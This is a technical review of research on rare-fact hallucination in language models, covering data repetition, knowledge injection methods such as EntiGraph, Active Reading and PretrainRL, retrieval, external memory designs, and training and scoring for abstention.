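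Their simpler tests on bigram models show that repetition reduces hallucination only when some statements are repeated more than others. Adding one extra copy of about 6% of the training statements halved hallucination in some cases. Adding an extra copy of every statement would change nothing, because a bigram model's probabilities depend only on relative counts.

The repeated examples also lengthened the training that produced the 40% result. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times makes each pass over the data 45% longer. If the length had to stay the same, the remaining examples would each be seen about 31% less often during that stage.

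Miao and Kearns suggest repeating only the facts that appear once, but haven't tested the idea. It would work differently, because it could teach the model facts it had barely learned. It would also reduce the singleton rate to zero without adding any facts that the data lack. A web corpus has no list of such single-appearance facts, and a search for rare statements would also turn up mistakes, rumours and private details, which a developer wouldn't want to repeat.

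### Whether repetition and deduplication conflict

Miao and Kearns present their results as a challenge to the idea that deduplication is always beneficial. Their results are evidence against removing all repeated text, as are the low factual scores that Wang and colleagues found when they kept one copy of each passage. But deduplication mostly removes boilerplate that nobody chose to repeat, and a developer can remove that and then repeat chosen text on purpose.

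Some developers already combine deduplication with upsampling. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a method called rehydration, which reduces each group of near-identical documents to one, then repeats that document a number of times that depends on the group's size. Rehydration helped even in languages where deduplication alone made little difference. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, whose data pipeline combines deduplication, upsampling and newly generated text about chosen topics.

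Repeating a passage in the training data makes a model more likely to reproduce it word for word, which *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the most widely corroborated result in research on memorisation. This is a problem if the passage contains someone's phone number or copyrighted text. Rewording the passage each time avoids much of the verbatim copying, but a model that learns a private fact from ten different wordings can still reveal it.

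### Whether editing the data creates new biases

Repeating selected facts in the training data can distort what a model writes. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. They compare this to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. A model could also give a repeated fact in place of a similar, rarer one. Upsampling Wikipedia favours the subjects its editors have chosen to write about.

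The usual reply is that unedited data is biased too. In their survey, Badhe and colleagues describe models that rank American holidays accurately but do much worse on important events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Developers also change how often facts appear whenever they filter or deduplicate data, whether or not they consider that effect.

Leaving the data alone is not neutral, but that doesn't show that a particular edit is an improvement. Evening out the frequencies also removes useful information about how often people write about something. Most people who ask when Michael Jordan was born mean the basketball player, and a model can infer this because he appears far more often than other people of that name. If every Michael Jordan appeared equally often, the model would lose that clue. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) similarly notes that deduplication may do harm by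 removing information about how often documents naturally occur. The xGen-small developers instead record how often each document appeared and use the count as one of several signals when choosing training text.

### What a convincing trial would need

No published trial has rebalanced facts in a full-scale pretraining run and measured the effects on common and rare facts separately. Wang and colleagues come closest in scale, but they did not sort their questions by how often the relevant facts appeared in the data.

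To isolate the effect of how often facts appear, a trial would have to keep the model, the total number of tokens and the training schedule the same, and change only the mix of text. In the experiments of *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating a source more often also made the run longer and added more general text, so the results combine the effects of all three changes.

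Full-scale runs are expensive, so developers usually test mixtures on small ones, where the number of repeats can differ greatly from the full run. Suppose a source of 5 billion tokens makes up 5% of a trillion-token run, so the model trains on it ten times. In a test run of 10 billion tokens with the same 5% share, the model trains on only a tenth of the source and repeats none of it. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this as a reason why small tests mislead. Developers can correct the mismatch by shrinking every source by the same factor as the run, here to 1% of its original size, so that the small model also makes ten passes.

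Even then, a small model may learn none of the rare facts because they appear less often than it needs, as Gu and colleagues found. A trial would therefore need to test models of several sizes, including at least one close to the size developers intend to release.

The test questions should cover three groups of facts: those that gained exposures, rare ones that the edit left alone, and common ones that lost exposures. Researchers would need to report correct answers, false answers and abstentions for each group. An average over many tests can hide the effect on factual accuracy, as happened when keeping one copy of each passage raised the average score but lowered the factual ones. Planting some invented facts would give exact exposure counts. It would also show whether a rewriting model was adding facts from its own training data, since that data couldn't include the invented ones.

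A model may get a rare fact wrong because the fact appears too rarely in the training data or because a competing fact appears much more often. To test these causes separately, one training run could add examples of the rare fact, and another could remove examples of the competing fact and replace them with unrelated text.

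## Trials of injecting missing facts into a trained model

Rebalancing the pretraining data means training a model again from the start. A developer who wants an existing model to learn particular facts can instead try knowledge injection, which is further training on text that states those facts. This directly addresses scarcity by adding exposures. However, learning new facts can damage the model's knowledge of old ones, as Zucchet and colleagues saw when they added new people to the training data late in training.

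### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on questions paired with the right answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed that this can make a model worse at questions it could already answer. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and questions built from Wikidata triples. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of solved examples, each time recording the most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which happened for 36% of the questions.

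They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes over the data, accuracy on separate test questions peaked. At that point the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out of the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and the more of them there were, the lower its test accuracy. A linear formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

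test accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set that is known examples the model has learned, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and a model that has learned all the examples should score about 36.4%.

Training on unknown facts alone did far more damage. Accuracy on the best-known facts fell from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8% by the end of training. Stopping early avoids most of this loss, but then the model doesn't learn the new facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later controlled studies in which fine-tuning on unknown facts also increased hallucination in long answers and with the kind of data used to train assistants.

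Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented a set of people and taught a small model about some of them through continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about birth year, death year, university and field of study. When every fine-tuning question about one of these attributes concerned an unfamiliar person, accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Even a few unfamiliar facts did severe harm if the data contained no familiar facts of the same type.

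Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts also weakened the model's attention to the person's name. This looks like the shortcut described earlier, in which a model answers from the relation and ignores the subject. *PRISM* (2026) cites Ghosal and colleagues, who similarly found that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can lead to generic but plausible answers even when the model has the relevant knowledge. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, adding a few familiar facts near the end of training restored attention to the name and repaired much of the damage.

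### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. When they left the unknown facts out of the training, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

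They considered three explanations. Fine-tuning might teach a model to answer even when it doesn't know, new facts might use up its capacity, or they might interfere with stored facts about similar things. To tell these apart, they taught the model which countries various invented places are in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", built from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. When there were a million of them, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes.

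Mixing pieces of code into the realistic names gave results in between. These are the results for 10,000 new facts, along with how closely the model's internal representations of the invented places resembled those of real cities before fine-tuning:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
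| Realistic, with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which one shared set of weights links each subject's internal representation k to its answer. When training adds a fact about a new subject j, the score of any answer for an old subject h changes by roughly

learning rate × push towards the new answer × (k_j · k_h)

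The last factor measures how much the two representations overlap. Bergadena's representation overlaps with Milan's, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece. Learning the same about a random code produces an equally strong push, but it has little effect on Milan because the code's representation overlaps little with Milan's.

This experiment is close to the test of competition suggested earlier, which would hold the number of facts fixed and vary how similar the subjects are. Lack of capacity can't explain the result. Picking one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such answers need about 8 million bits, and by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate a model of this size can store about 3 billion. But the experiment shows that later facts displace earlier ones, and it doesn't show that frequent facts displace rare ones. In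 pretraining, old and new facts are mixed together, so a model has more chances to correct such errors.

The results are weaker evidence against the first explanation because Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get that question right. A model that had learned to guess would also guess on questions it could never answer, which their measure excludes.

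Two remedies reduced the loss of known facts. Self-distillation trains the model on known facts for one pass, freezes a copy, and then trains the model on all the facts while penalising it for drifting from the copy's output probabilities. This cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as with standard fine-tuning. Updating only the attention layers kept accuracy on known facts at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones, so this method suits developers who want to change a model's behaviour without adding facts. Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and responses. Factual accuracy there fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

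### Turning a small source into a large corpus

Continued pretraining can use documents without anyone writing questions, but a small collection gives the model very few exposures to each fact. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) continued training Llama 3 8B on the original text of 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. The model then did worse on questions about these texts than before.

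Their method, EntiGraph, uses GPT-4 to expand the collection in two steps:

1. The model lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document.
2. It takes pairs and triples from the list and writes a new text about how they are related in that document.

This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount. After training on them, mixed with some general web text, Llama's accuracy on 4,609 four-option questions rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model reached 60.4% when a search system supplied passages from the articles, so training on the synthetic text gave 80% of the improvement that search did. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text. Adding more plain paraphrases helped much less, and Yang and colleagues stopped producing them at 38 million tokens.

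Rewriting adds no information, but Yang and colleagues suggest that it helps by making implied facts explicit. A book may say how A is related to B on one page and how B is related to C on another. A model trained on the book memorises those two links but not the one between A and C, which EntiGraph writes out. In their mathematical version of this idea, accuracy eventually levels off because the method can add only links that follow from the source.

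Yang and colleagues also counted false statements, which few injection trials do. They trained the models further to follow instructions, asked them to summarise the articles from the title and author alone, and had GPT-4 check each claim. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original articles added false claims but few relevant true ones. The EntiGraph model added more of the articles' main points, with only a small increase in false claims.

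The elaborate design may not be necessary. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used seven fixed prompts to generate texts such as a list of key concepts, a case study or a discussion between two readers. Training on these texts matched or outperformed EntiGraph and several other methods with the same number of training tokens. Accuracy on questions about 200 Wikipedia passages rose from 58.2% with five generated texts per passage to 70.7% with 27. Methods that train the text generator by reinforcement learning did well with small amounts of text, but their output became repetitive as the amount grew.

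### Active Reading

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) have the model propose study strategies suited to each document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a person to related facts. The model then applies each strategy separately to write new training text. In one version, the prompt also describes the kind of test the model will be given.

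The researchers tested this on SimpleWikiQA, a set of 3,449 obscure questions from SimpleQA whose answers are in Wikipedia. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on text derived from the relevant articles, using about four billion generated words for each method and mixing in 10% general text:

| Training text | Correct on SimpleWikiQA |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
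| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, with the test described | 66.3% |

The original model scored 65.9% with the right article in front of it, about the same as the best result from memory.

Lin and colleagues think Active Reading worked better than generated questions and answers because its texts were more varied. Coverage doesn't explain the difference, since the questions and answers contained slightly more of the tested facts. Active Reading also doesn't depend on a stronger model supplying extra knowledge. The 8B model learned more from its own texts than from a 70B model's texts, with which it scored 62.3%.

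The test was favourable because the researchers chose exactly the articles that contain the answers. When they added other articles, recall fell substantially, even though the enlarged set was still less than 2% of Wikipedia. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one of the weaker models named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in a different year and appears in the same article. This looks like competition between neighbouring facts, since the model had trained heavily on that article.

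A higher learning rate and a much larger amount of general text brought recall back, although the number of training steps on the relevant articles stayed the same. Lin and colleagues don't know why general text helps. It may restore abilities that recall depends on, or make it easier for the model to learn new facts.

They then applied the method to all six million Wikipedia articles, producing a trillion tokens. Their model, WikiExpert, made four passes over these and an equal amount of general text, for a total of eight trillion tokens. That is more than half of the 15 trillion that Yang and colleagues give for the original training of leading open models. The improvement was largest on SimpleQA, which asks about rare facts:

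| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | WikiExpert 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 7.3% | 23.5% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 29.0% | 31.2% | 41.5% |
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.5% | 82.7% |

WikiExpert scored 23.5%, far below the 66.3% in the smaller experiment, partly because it had about a thousand times as many articles to learn. It also had less text about each one, roughly 170,000 generated tokens compared with about 700,000 words in the smaller experiment. The published scores don't separate false answers from abstentions.

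### When more injection does harm

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, looked for the point where extra exposures stop helping. They inserted facts during pretraining rather than afterwards, which let them control every exposure. They took 28,108 Wikidata triples, removed passages containing those facts from a web corpus, and inserted template sentences such as "The capital of X is Y" between 10 and 10,000 times per fact. They trained models with 137 million to three billion weights and checked which of four answers each model assigned the highest probability.

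Recall rose with the number of insertions and then fell, eventually below that of a model that had never seen the inserted sentences. Lv and colleagues call this memory collapse. With F as the number of insertions per fact, they describe recall as

P(F) = a · F^b · e^(−cF)

where a, b and c are fitted to each model. The factor F^b represents the benefit of repetition and e^(−cF) the harm. The slope is zero at F = b/c, which is the best number of insertions. Larger models recalled more facts but reached their peak at fewer insertions. Training on 75 or 100 billion tokens instead of 58 billion moved the peak to more insertions, probably because the facts were more spread out and the models had more time to forget them.

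A second formula predicts the best number of insertions from the computing power C used in training:

best F = A/C^α + E

with A, α and E again fitted to the data. A developer could use it to choose a number for a large model after testing only small ones, though the largest model Lv and colleagues trained had three billion weights.

It is not clear why recall collapses. At ten tokens per sentence, even 10,000 insertions of every fact would add only about 2.8 billion tokens to a corpus of 58 billion, so the inserted sentences would hardly crowd out the other text. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models stored more after 1,000 exposures than after 100. One possible cause is the rote learning described earlier, since each fact always appears in the same sentence while the test asks a question. Lv and colleagues found that varying the wording made little difference except in very small models,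 but they tested this only at 100 insertions per fact. Varied wording could matter more at several thousand.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, found a similar collapse when they trained existing models on generated questions that were too similar in meaning. Here too, larger models collapsed sooner and more training data delayed the collapse. Choosing questions that differed more in meaning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on SimpleQA from 3.5% to 8.0%, while a random selection raised it to 6.0%. They removed generated questions that overlapped with the test questions, so the gain did not come simply from training on the test.

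### PretrainRL

PretrainRL, the method that Liu and colleagues built on their account of competition, makes likely false answers less probable while teaching the right ones. Despite its name, it starts from base models that have finished pretraining. It works as follows:

1. The model answers each question, such as "What is the capital of Arno?", and beam search collects its most probable answers.
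2. For each type of question, the researchers find the 20 answers the model tends to give most often. For capitals, these might include Rome.
3. They pair the right answer, here Florence, with five wrong answers picked at random from the 20.
4. They train the model on these pairs with two losses added together.

The first is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers normally use to train assistants on human preferences:

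L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ log(p(right)/p₀(right)) − log(p(wrong)/p₀(wrong)) ] )

Here p is the model's current probability for an answer, p₀ is its probability before this training, σ is the sigmoid, and β, set to 0.1, controls the strength. The loss falls when the right answer gains on the wrong one. That can happen without the right answer becoming any more likely, if the wrong one becomes less likely. Liu and colleagues therefore add the ordinary next-word loss on the right answer:

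L = L_DPO + λ · L_next-word

where λ sets its weight. These are the results on PopQA:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.05% | 16.32% | 23.66% |
| Preference loss only | 9.67% | 13.08% | 15.68% |
| Next-word loss only (continued training) | 29.97% | 38.53% | 13.40% |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.69% | 48.61% | 50.16% |

The largest model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 19.41% to 63.44%. Liu and colleagues also report the hit ratio (HR), the share of questions for which the right answer appears anywhere among the 50 candidates from beam search. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 31.60% to 66.39%. A higher HR is better, although the abbreviation is easy to mistake for "hallucination rate".

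Liu and colleagues appear to have tested the models on the same questions they used for training. They removed ambiguous items from PopQA, repeated the remaining 12,518 questions three times to get about 38,000 training examples, and describe no separate test questions. The scores therefore measure how many of the listed facts a model can store, and Qwen3-4B still missed 62% of the facts it had just been trained on. The scores are not evidence that the model makes fewer false statements about anything else.

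PretrainRL's lead over continued training doesn't show that rival answers were keeping the model from giving the right ones, because the preference loss also raises the probability of the right answer. Using random wrong answers in the pairs would be a better control. The baseline may also have been weak, since continued training lowered Llama's accuracy on the questions it covered. All the methods used the same training settings, which may have suited PretrainRL better.

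Suppressing common answers is also risky, since they are common partly because they are often right. Training a model not to answer "Rome" to many questions about capitals could make it less likely to give that answer for Italy. To check for this, researchers would have to separately score the questions whose right answer is a common one.

Liu and colleagues did test Qwen3-4B's other abilities:

| Test | Before | After PretrainRL | After supervised fine-tuning |
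|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 50.81 | 49.06 | 29.38 |
| MMLU (exam questions in English) | 52.39 | 52.01 | 31.76 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 14.46 | 17.22 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.62 | 80.97 | 0.53 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 71.80 | 66.07 | 4.02 |

The paper describes this as no noticeable decline, but a loss of 5.7 points on BBH is noticeable. The near-zero scores after supervised fine-tuning may be because the model had learned to answer everything in a few words, which would make it fail any task that requires step-by-step reasoning. If so, the model lost less ability than the scores suggest.

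Liu and colleagues recommend using PretrainRL before a model is trained as an assistant, arguing that its knowledge is easier to change then. In their tests on Qwen3-4B, however, the gain was only slightly larger for the base version (24.6 points) than for the assistant version (22.5 points).

### Knowledge editing

Knowledge editing is meant to change individual facts in a model without retraining it on a body of text. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT locate the weights where a model seems to store a fact, then alter them so that the model associates the subject with a different object. Other methods leave the weights unchanged, store the edits outside the model, and add the relevant ones to the prompt.

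Editing suits a few corrections, such as a change of prime minister. Liu and colleagues warn that many edits can degrade a model's general abilities and make it forget other facts, and Li and colleagues note that ROME and MEMIT perform poorly on large updates. Kaplan and colleagues' account of fine-tuning suggests one reason. If similar subjects share weights, editing a fact about one slightly shifts the model's answers about the others, and these shifts accumulate over thousands of edits.

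An edit also covers only the fact it specifies. If an edit changes a footballer's club, the model may still name the old club's city when asked where the player works. Yang and colleagues mention a method that works out the consequences of an edit and trains the model on them too, which makes each edit more work. Adding the missing long-tail facts this way would take millions of edits, and someone would have to supply every triple.

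### How the methods compare

The scores below come from different tests, so they can't rank the methods, but they do show what each one needs and risks:

| Method | What someone must supply | Facts gained | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Every question and answer | About 95% of 8,000 new facts | 15 points lost on known facts |
| The same with self-distillation | Every question and answer | Nearly as many | About 2 points lost on known facts |
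| EntiGraph | Documents | 39.5% to 56.2% on questions about 265 texts | General text mixed in to limit damage |
| Active Reading, selected articles | Documents | 7.4% to 66.3% on SimpleWikiQA | Needs more general text as the collection grows |
| Active Reading, all of Wikipedia | Documents | 7.3% to 23.5% on SimpleQA | Small gains on questions about more common facts |
| PretrainRL, Qwen3-4B | Every question and answer | 13.05% to 37.69% on the training questions | 5.7 points lost on BBH, less elsewhere |
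| Knowledge editing | Every fact | One fact per edit | Damage grows with the number of edits |

Supplying documents is much easier than supplying facts. A hospital can hand over its guidelines without knowing which sentences a model has failed to learn, whereas PretrainRL and editing need the right answer to each question beforehand. But the document-based methods, Active Reading and EntiGraph, take a lot of computing time because they turn each document into hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. This is practical for a small collection. Doing it for all of Wikipedia took training on the scale of a new model, and the trained model answered fewer than a quarter of SimpleQA's questions correctly.

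None of these methods helps with a rare fact that is missing from the list or the documents. If a user asks about one, the model is as likely to invent an answer as before, and perhaps more likely if the training has taught it to answer every question.

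## Retrieval, external memory and abstention as alternatives

Rebalancing and knowledge injection, including PretrainRL, are meant to store rare facts in a model's weights. Developers can also accept gaps in the weights and let the model look facts up or decline to answer. Some newer designs pretrain the model to rely on a separate memory for rare facts.

### Looking facts up

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model relevant text to read along with the question:

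1. A program splits a collection such as Wikipedia into short passages and indexes them in advance.
2. When a question arrives, a search program called a retriever scores the passages against it and returns the best few.
3. The system adds these passages to the prompt.
4. The model answers using the passages and whatever it has stored.

A fact then needs to appear only once in the collection, however rare it was in the training data.

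Kandpal and colleagues first tested ideal retrieval by giving GPT-Neo models the 300 words surrounding the answer in the right Wikipedia article. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose sharply, especially for rare facts, and the models now did better on rare facts than on common ones.

In practice, a retriever has to find the passage. Kandpal and colleagues used BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. With the top three paragraphs in the prompt, the models scored higher than they did without retrieval at every level of fact frequency, most clearly on rare facts.

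A mild dependence on frequency remained, because BM25 was somewhat better at finding answers that appeared in many training documents. One likely reason is that facts that are rare in the training data are also rare in Wikipedia, which gives the retriever fewer chances to find them. For TriviaQA questions, the number of relevant documents in Wikipedia had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 with the number in each of four training corpora.

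### Looking up only unpopular subjects

An irrelevant retrieved passage may mislead a model that would have answered correctly from memory. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed adaptive retrieval, which retrieves passages only when the popularity of a question's subject, measured by Wikipedia page views, is below a threshold.

In later results from *RPDR*, BM25 passages raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on PopQA questions about the rarest subjects from 22.7% to 30.5%, but lowered it on questions about the most common subjects from 50.3% to 42.6%. Using BM25 only for the rarest subjects would therefore have done better than using it for every question or for none.

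A rule based on page views would still rely on the model's memory for obscure facts about popular subjects, and a familiar name makes the model less likely to decline to answer.

### Why retrievers confuse rare names

BM25 can miss a relevant passage that uses different words from the question. Dense retrievers avoid this by using a neural network to convert the question and passages into vectors, and they select the passages whose vectors best match the question's. But the network's training text contains few examples of rare names, so it may not represent them precisely.

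*RPDR* reports an example in which a dense retriever called Contriever was given the question of where John XIX was born. It returned a passage about John X of Antioch, who was born in Syria, instead of the passage about Pope John XIX, who was born in Rome. The retriever matched the common word "John" but missed the numeral. This resembles competition, except that the confusion occurs in the search step, before the model has read anything.

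The table shows how often the top ten passages contained the answer to a PopQA question:

| Retriever | Rarest subjects | Less common | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed, a larger dense retriever | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |
| RPDR or BM25, chosen for each question | 79.1% | 78.7% | 81.3% |

RPDR is Contriever trained further on generated questions about less popular subjects. The method selects questions by having a second network reconstruct the text from its vector. If the network reconstructed "John XIX" as "John X", the method would discard the example because the vector had lost the distinction. Training on the same number of randomly chosen questions reached 66.8% on the rarest subjects, so about two thirds of the gain over Contriever came from the extra questions and one third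 from the selection. The gain may be smaller on questions that users write, because the generated questions resemble PopQA's.

With passages retrieved by RPDR, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 41.4% of the questions about the rarest subjects. On common subjects it answered 52.1% correctly, slightly more than the 50.3% it answered from memory. With a good enough retriever, adaptive retrieval may therefore save computing time without improving accuracy.

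The 41.4% is still far below the 74.5% of questions whose answer was in the top ten passages. Part of the gap may come from the measure, which counts any passage that contains "Rome", whether or not it gives the name of someone born there. A model may also answer from its stored knowledge instead of the retrieved passages.

In a review of 50 searches where RPDR failed, 72% of the errors involved names with unusual spellings or characters, such as "Ern Noskó". The selection step had excluded such names from training because the second network couldn't reconstruct them either. BM25 handles them better because it matches the letters directly, so *RPDR* adds a classifier that chooses between the two retrievers. Another 24% came from ambiguous questions, such as who created "Finale", the title of both an album and a song.

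Better search doesn't help if the fact is missing from the documents being searched. A search of Wikipedia won't find the year a village bakery opened if only a local newspaper reported it.

### A bank of extra weights

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple design that stores rare facts in weights that are used only for some questions. A small main model is always active, and a much larger memory bank supplies a few blocks of weights for each question.

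To build the bank, they sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 clusters, split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had four levels. Each cluster has its own block of weights, which is trained only on documents from that cluster. At the third level, for example, a block gets updates from about one document in 4,096, all on similar topics, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite a rare fact. When a question arrives, the system finds the closest cluster at each level and adds its block to the main model. The added blocks total about a tenth of the main model's size.

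In one test, models had to give the atomic numbers of chemical elements. A model with 1.4 billion weights scored 17% on the fifth of elements that appear least often in the training corpus. With the memory bank, it scored 83%.

The version with memory had also trained on another 1.1 trillion tokens, which could explain some of the improvement. Pouransari and colleagues controlled for this on a broader set of seven knowledge tests by attaching a fixed memory block of equal size for every question. The original model averaged 49.7%, the model with the fixed block 51.3%, and the model with blocks chosen for each question 54.9%, so most of the gain came from matching the block to the question.

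Atomic numbers are also not very rare facts. Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model with different training, answered 96.6% of them correctly both with and without a memory bank. A fact that appears once on the web might still be too rare for a block to learn, because blocks are trained by the same gradual updates as other weights.

When the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. This suggests that the bank stores the knowledge, but it also means that choosing the wrong block can hide a fact the system has learned.

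Memory layers, a related design, add a large store of learned entries to some of a model's layers. Pouransari and colleagues cite work in which memory layers improved scores on factual tests.

### A database the model learns to consult

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, moved facts out of the weights altogether. Their design, now called a limited-memory language model, works as follows:

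1. A language model marks the facts in the training text and copies them into a database, which in their main experiment held 54.6 million triples.
2. During pretraining, each fact appears in the text after a database query, but the training loss skips the fact itself. The model learns to write the query and use the result, with no reward for memorising the fact.
3. When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a query such as (Napoleon, birth date), and the system inserts the closest match from the database.

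In this design, a fact gets a database entry whether it appears once in the training text or a thousand times, provided the marking step finds it and copies it correctly.

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced the written query with a vector taken from the model's internal state, which can carry more of the context. They trained versions of a model with 360 million weights on the same Wikipedia text and built the database from that text too, so the ordinary model had seen the same facts. They tested the models on PopQA questions about subjects with fewer than 100 page views a month, and on a checked set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions:

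| Model | Rare subjects in PopQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.2% | 0.3% |
| Written queries | 26.6% | 5.6% |
| Vector queries | 46.5% | 21.2% |
| Vector queries, with the database switched off | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The last row shows that the improvement came from the database, not better recall. In a version also trained on web text, most of the remaining PopQA errors came from retrieving the wrong fact. The model also failed to look up some facts, and forcing a lookup before it answered raised scores by up to 9.3 percentage points. It rarely misused a fact it had retrieved.

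When the database has no close match, the model continues writing from its weights. Its training discouraged it from storing facts there, so it is likely to invent something. When Feldman and colleagues asked it for short biographies, its factual precision rose from 10.0 to 34.2 out of 100, so most of its claims were still unsupported. They did not test whether the model could learn to say "I don't know" when a search fails.

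It is also unclear how much a database would help larger models. Calderon and colleagues found that models store popular Wikipedia facts more often than rare ones, but that this gap is much wider in a small model, Gemma 3 4B, than in leading ones. A database would help a leading model mainly with facts more obscure than those in Wikipedia, or with facts it has stored but can't recall.

### Training a model to decline

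Some facts will be missing from both a model's weights and any collection it can search. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions have no available answer however well a model searches, so the model also needs to be able to abstain.

One way to teach a model to abstain is to ask it each training question several times. If it usually answers correctly, the developer keeps the right answer in the training example. If it never does, the developer replaces the answer with "I don't know". Fine-tuning on these examples can use the familiarity signals that models already develop in pretraining. Another way is reinforcement learning, with the highest reward for a right answer, a lower one for abstaining and the lowest for a wrong answer.

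The risk is that the model also declines questions it could have answered. In the version of their paper that *Nature* published in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. They gave the questions once without further instructions and once with an instruction to guess if unsure:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
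| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer another 61.7% of the questions, which raised its correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. Without the instruction, it therefore missed about one right answer for every ten wrong ones it avoided. Most users would probably accept that trade. A ranking based on accuracy alone still puts o4-mini ahead, even though o4-mini gave wrong answers almost four times as often.

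### Penalising wrong answers

A test that scores only accuracy gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers a model's score. A model with no information about someone's birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average by naming a random date.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives little credit, and an abstention may even score lower under its grading instructions than an answer rated fair that contains false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests encourage guessing, because developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods.

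Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only if the model's chance of being right is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure of an answer, the expected scores are:

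| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

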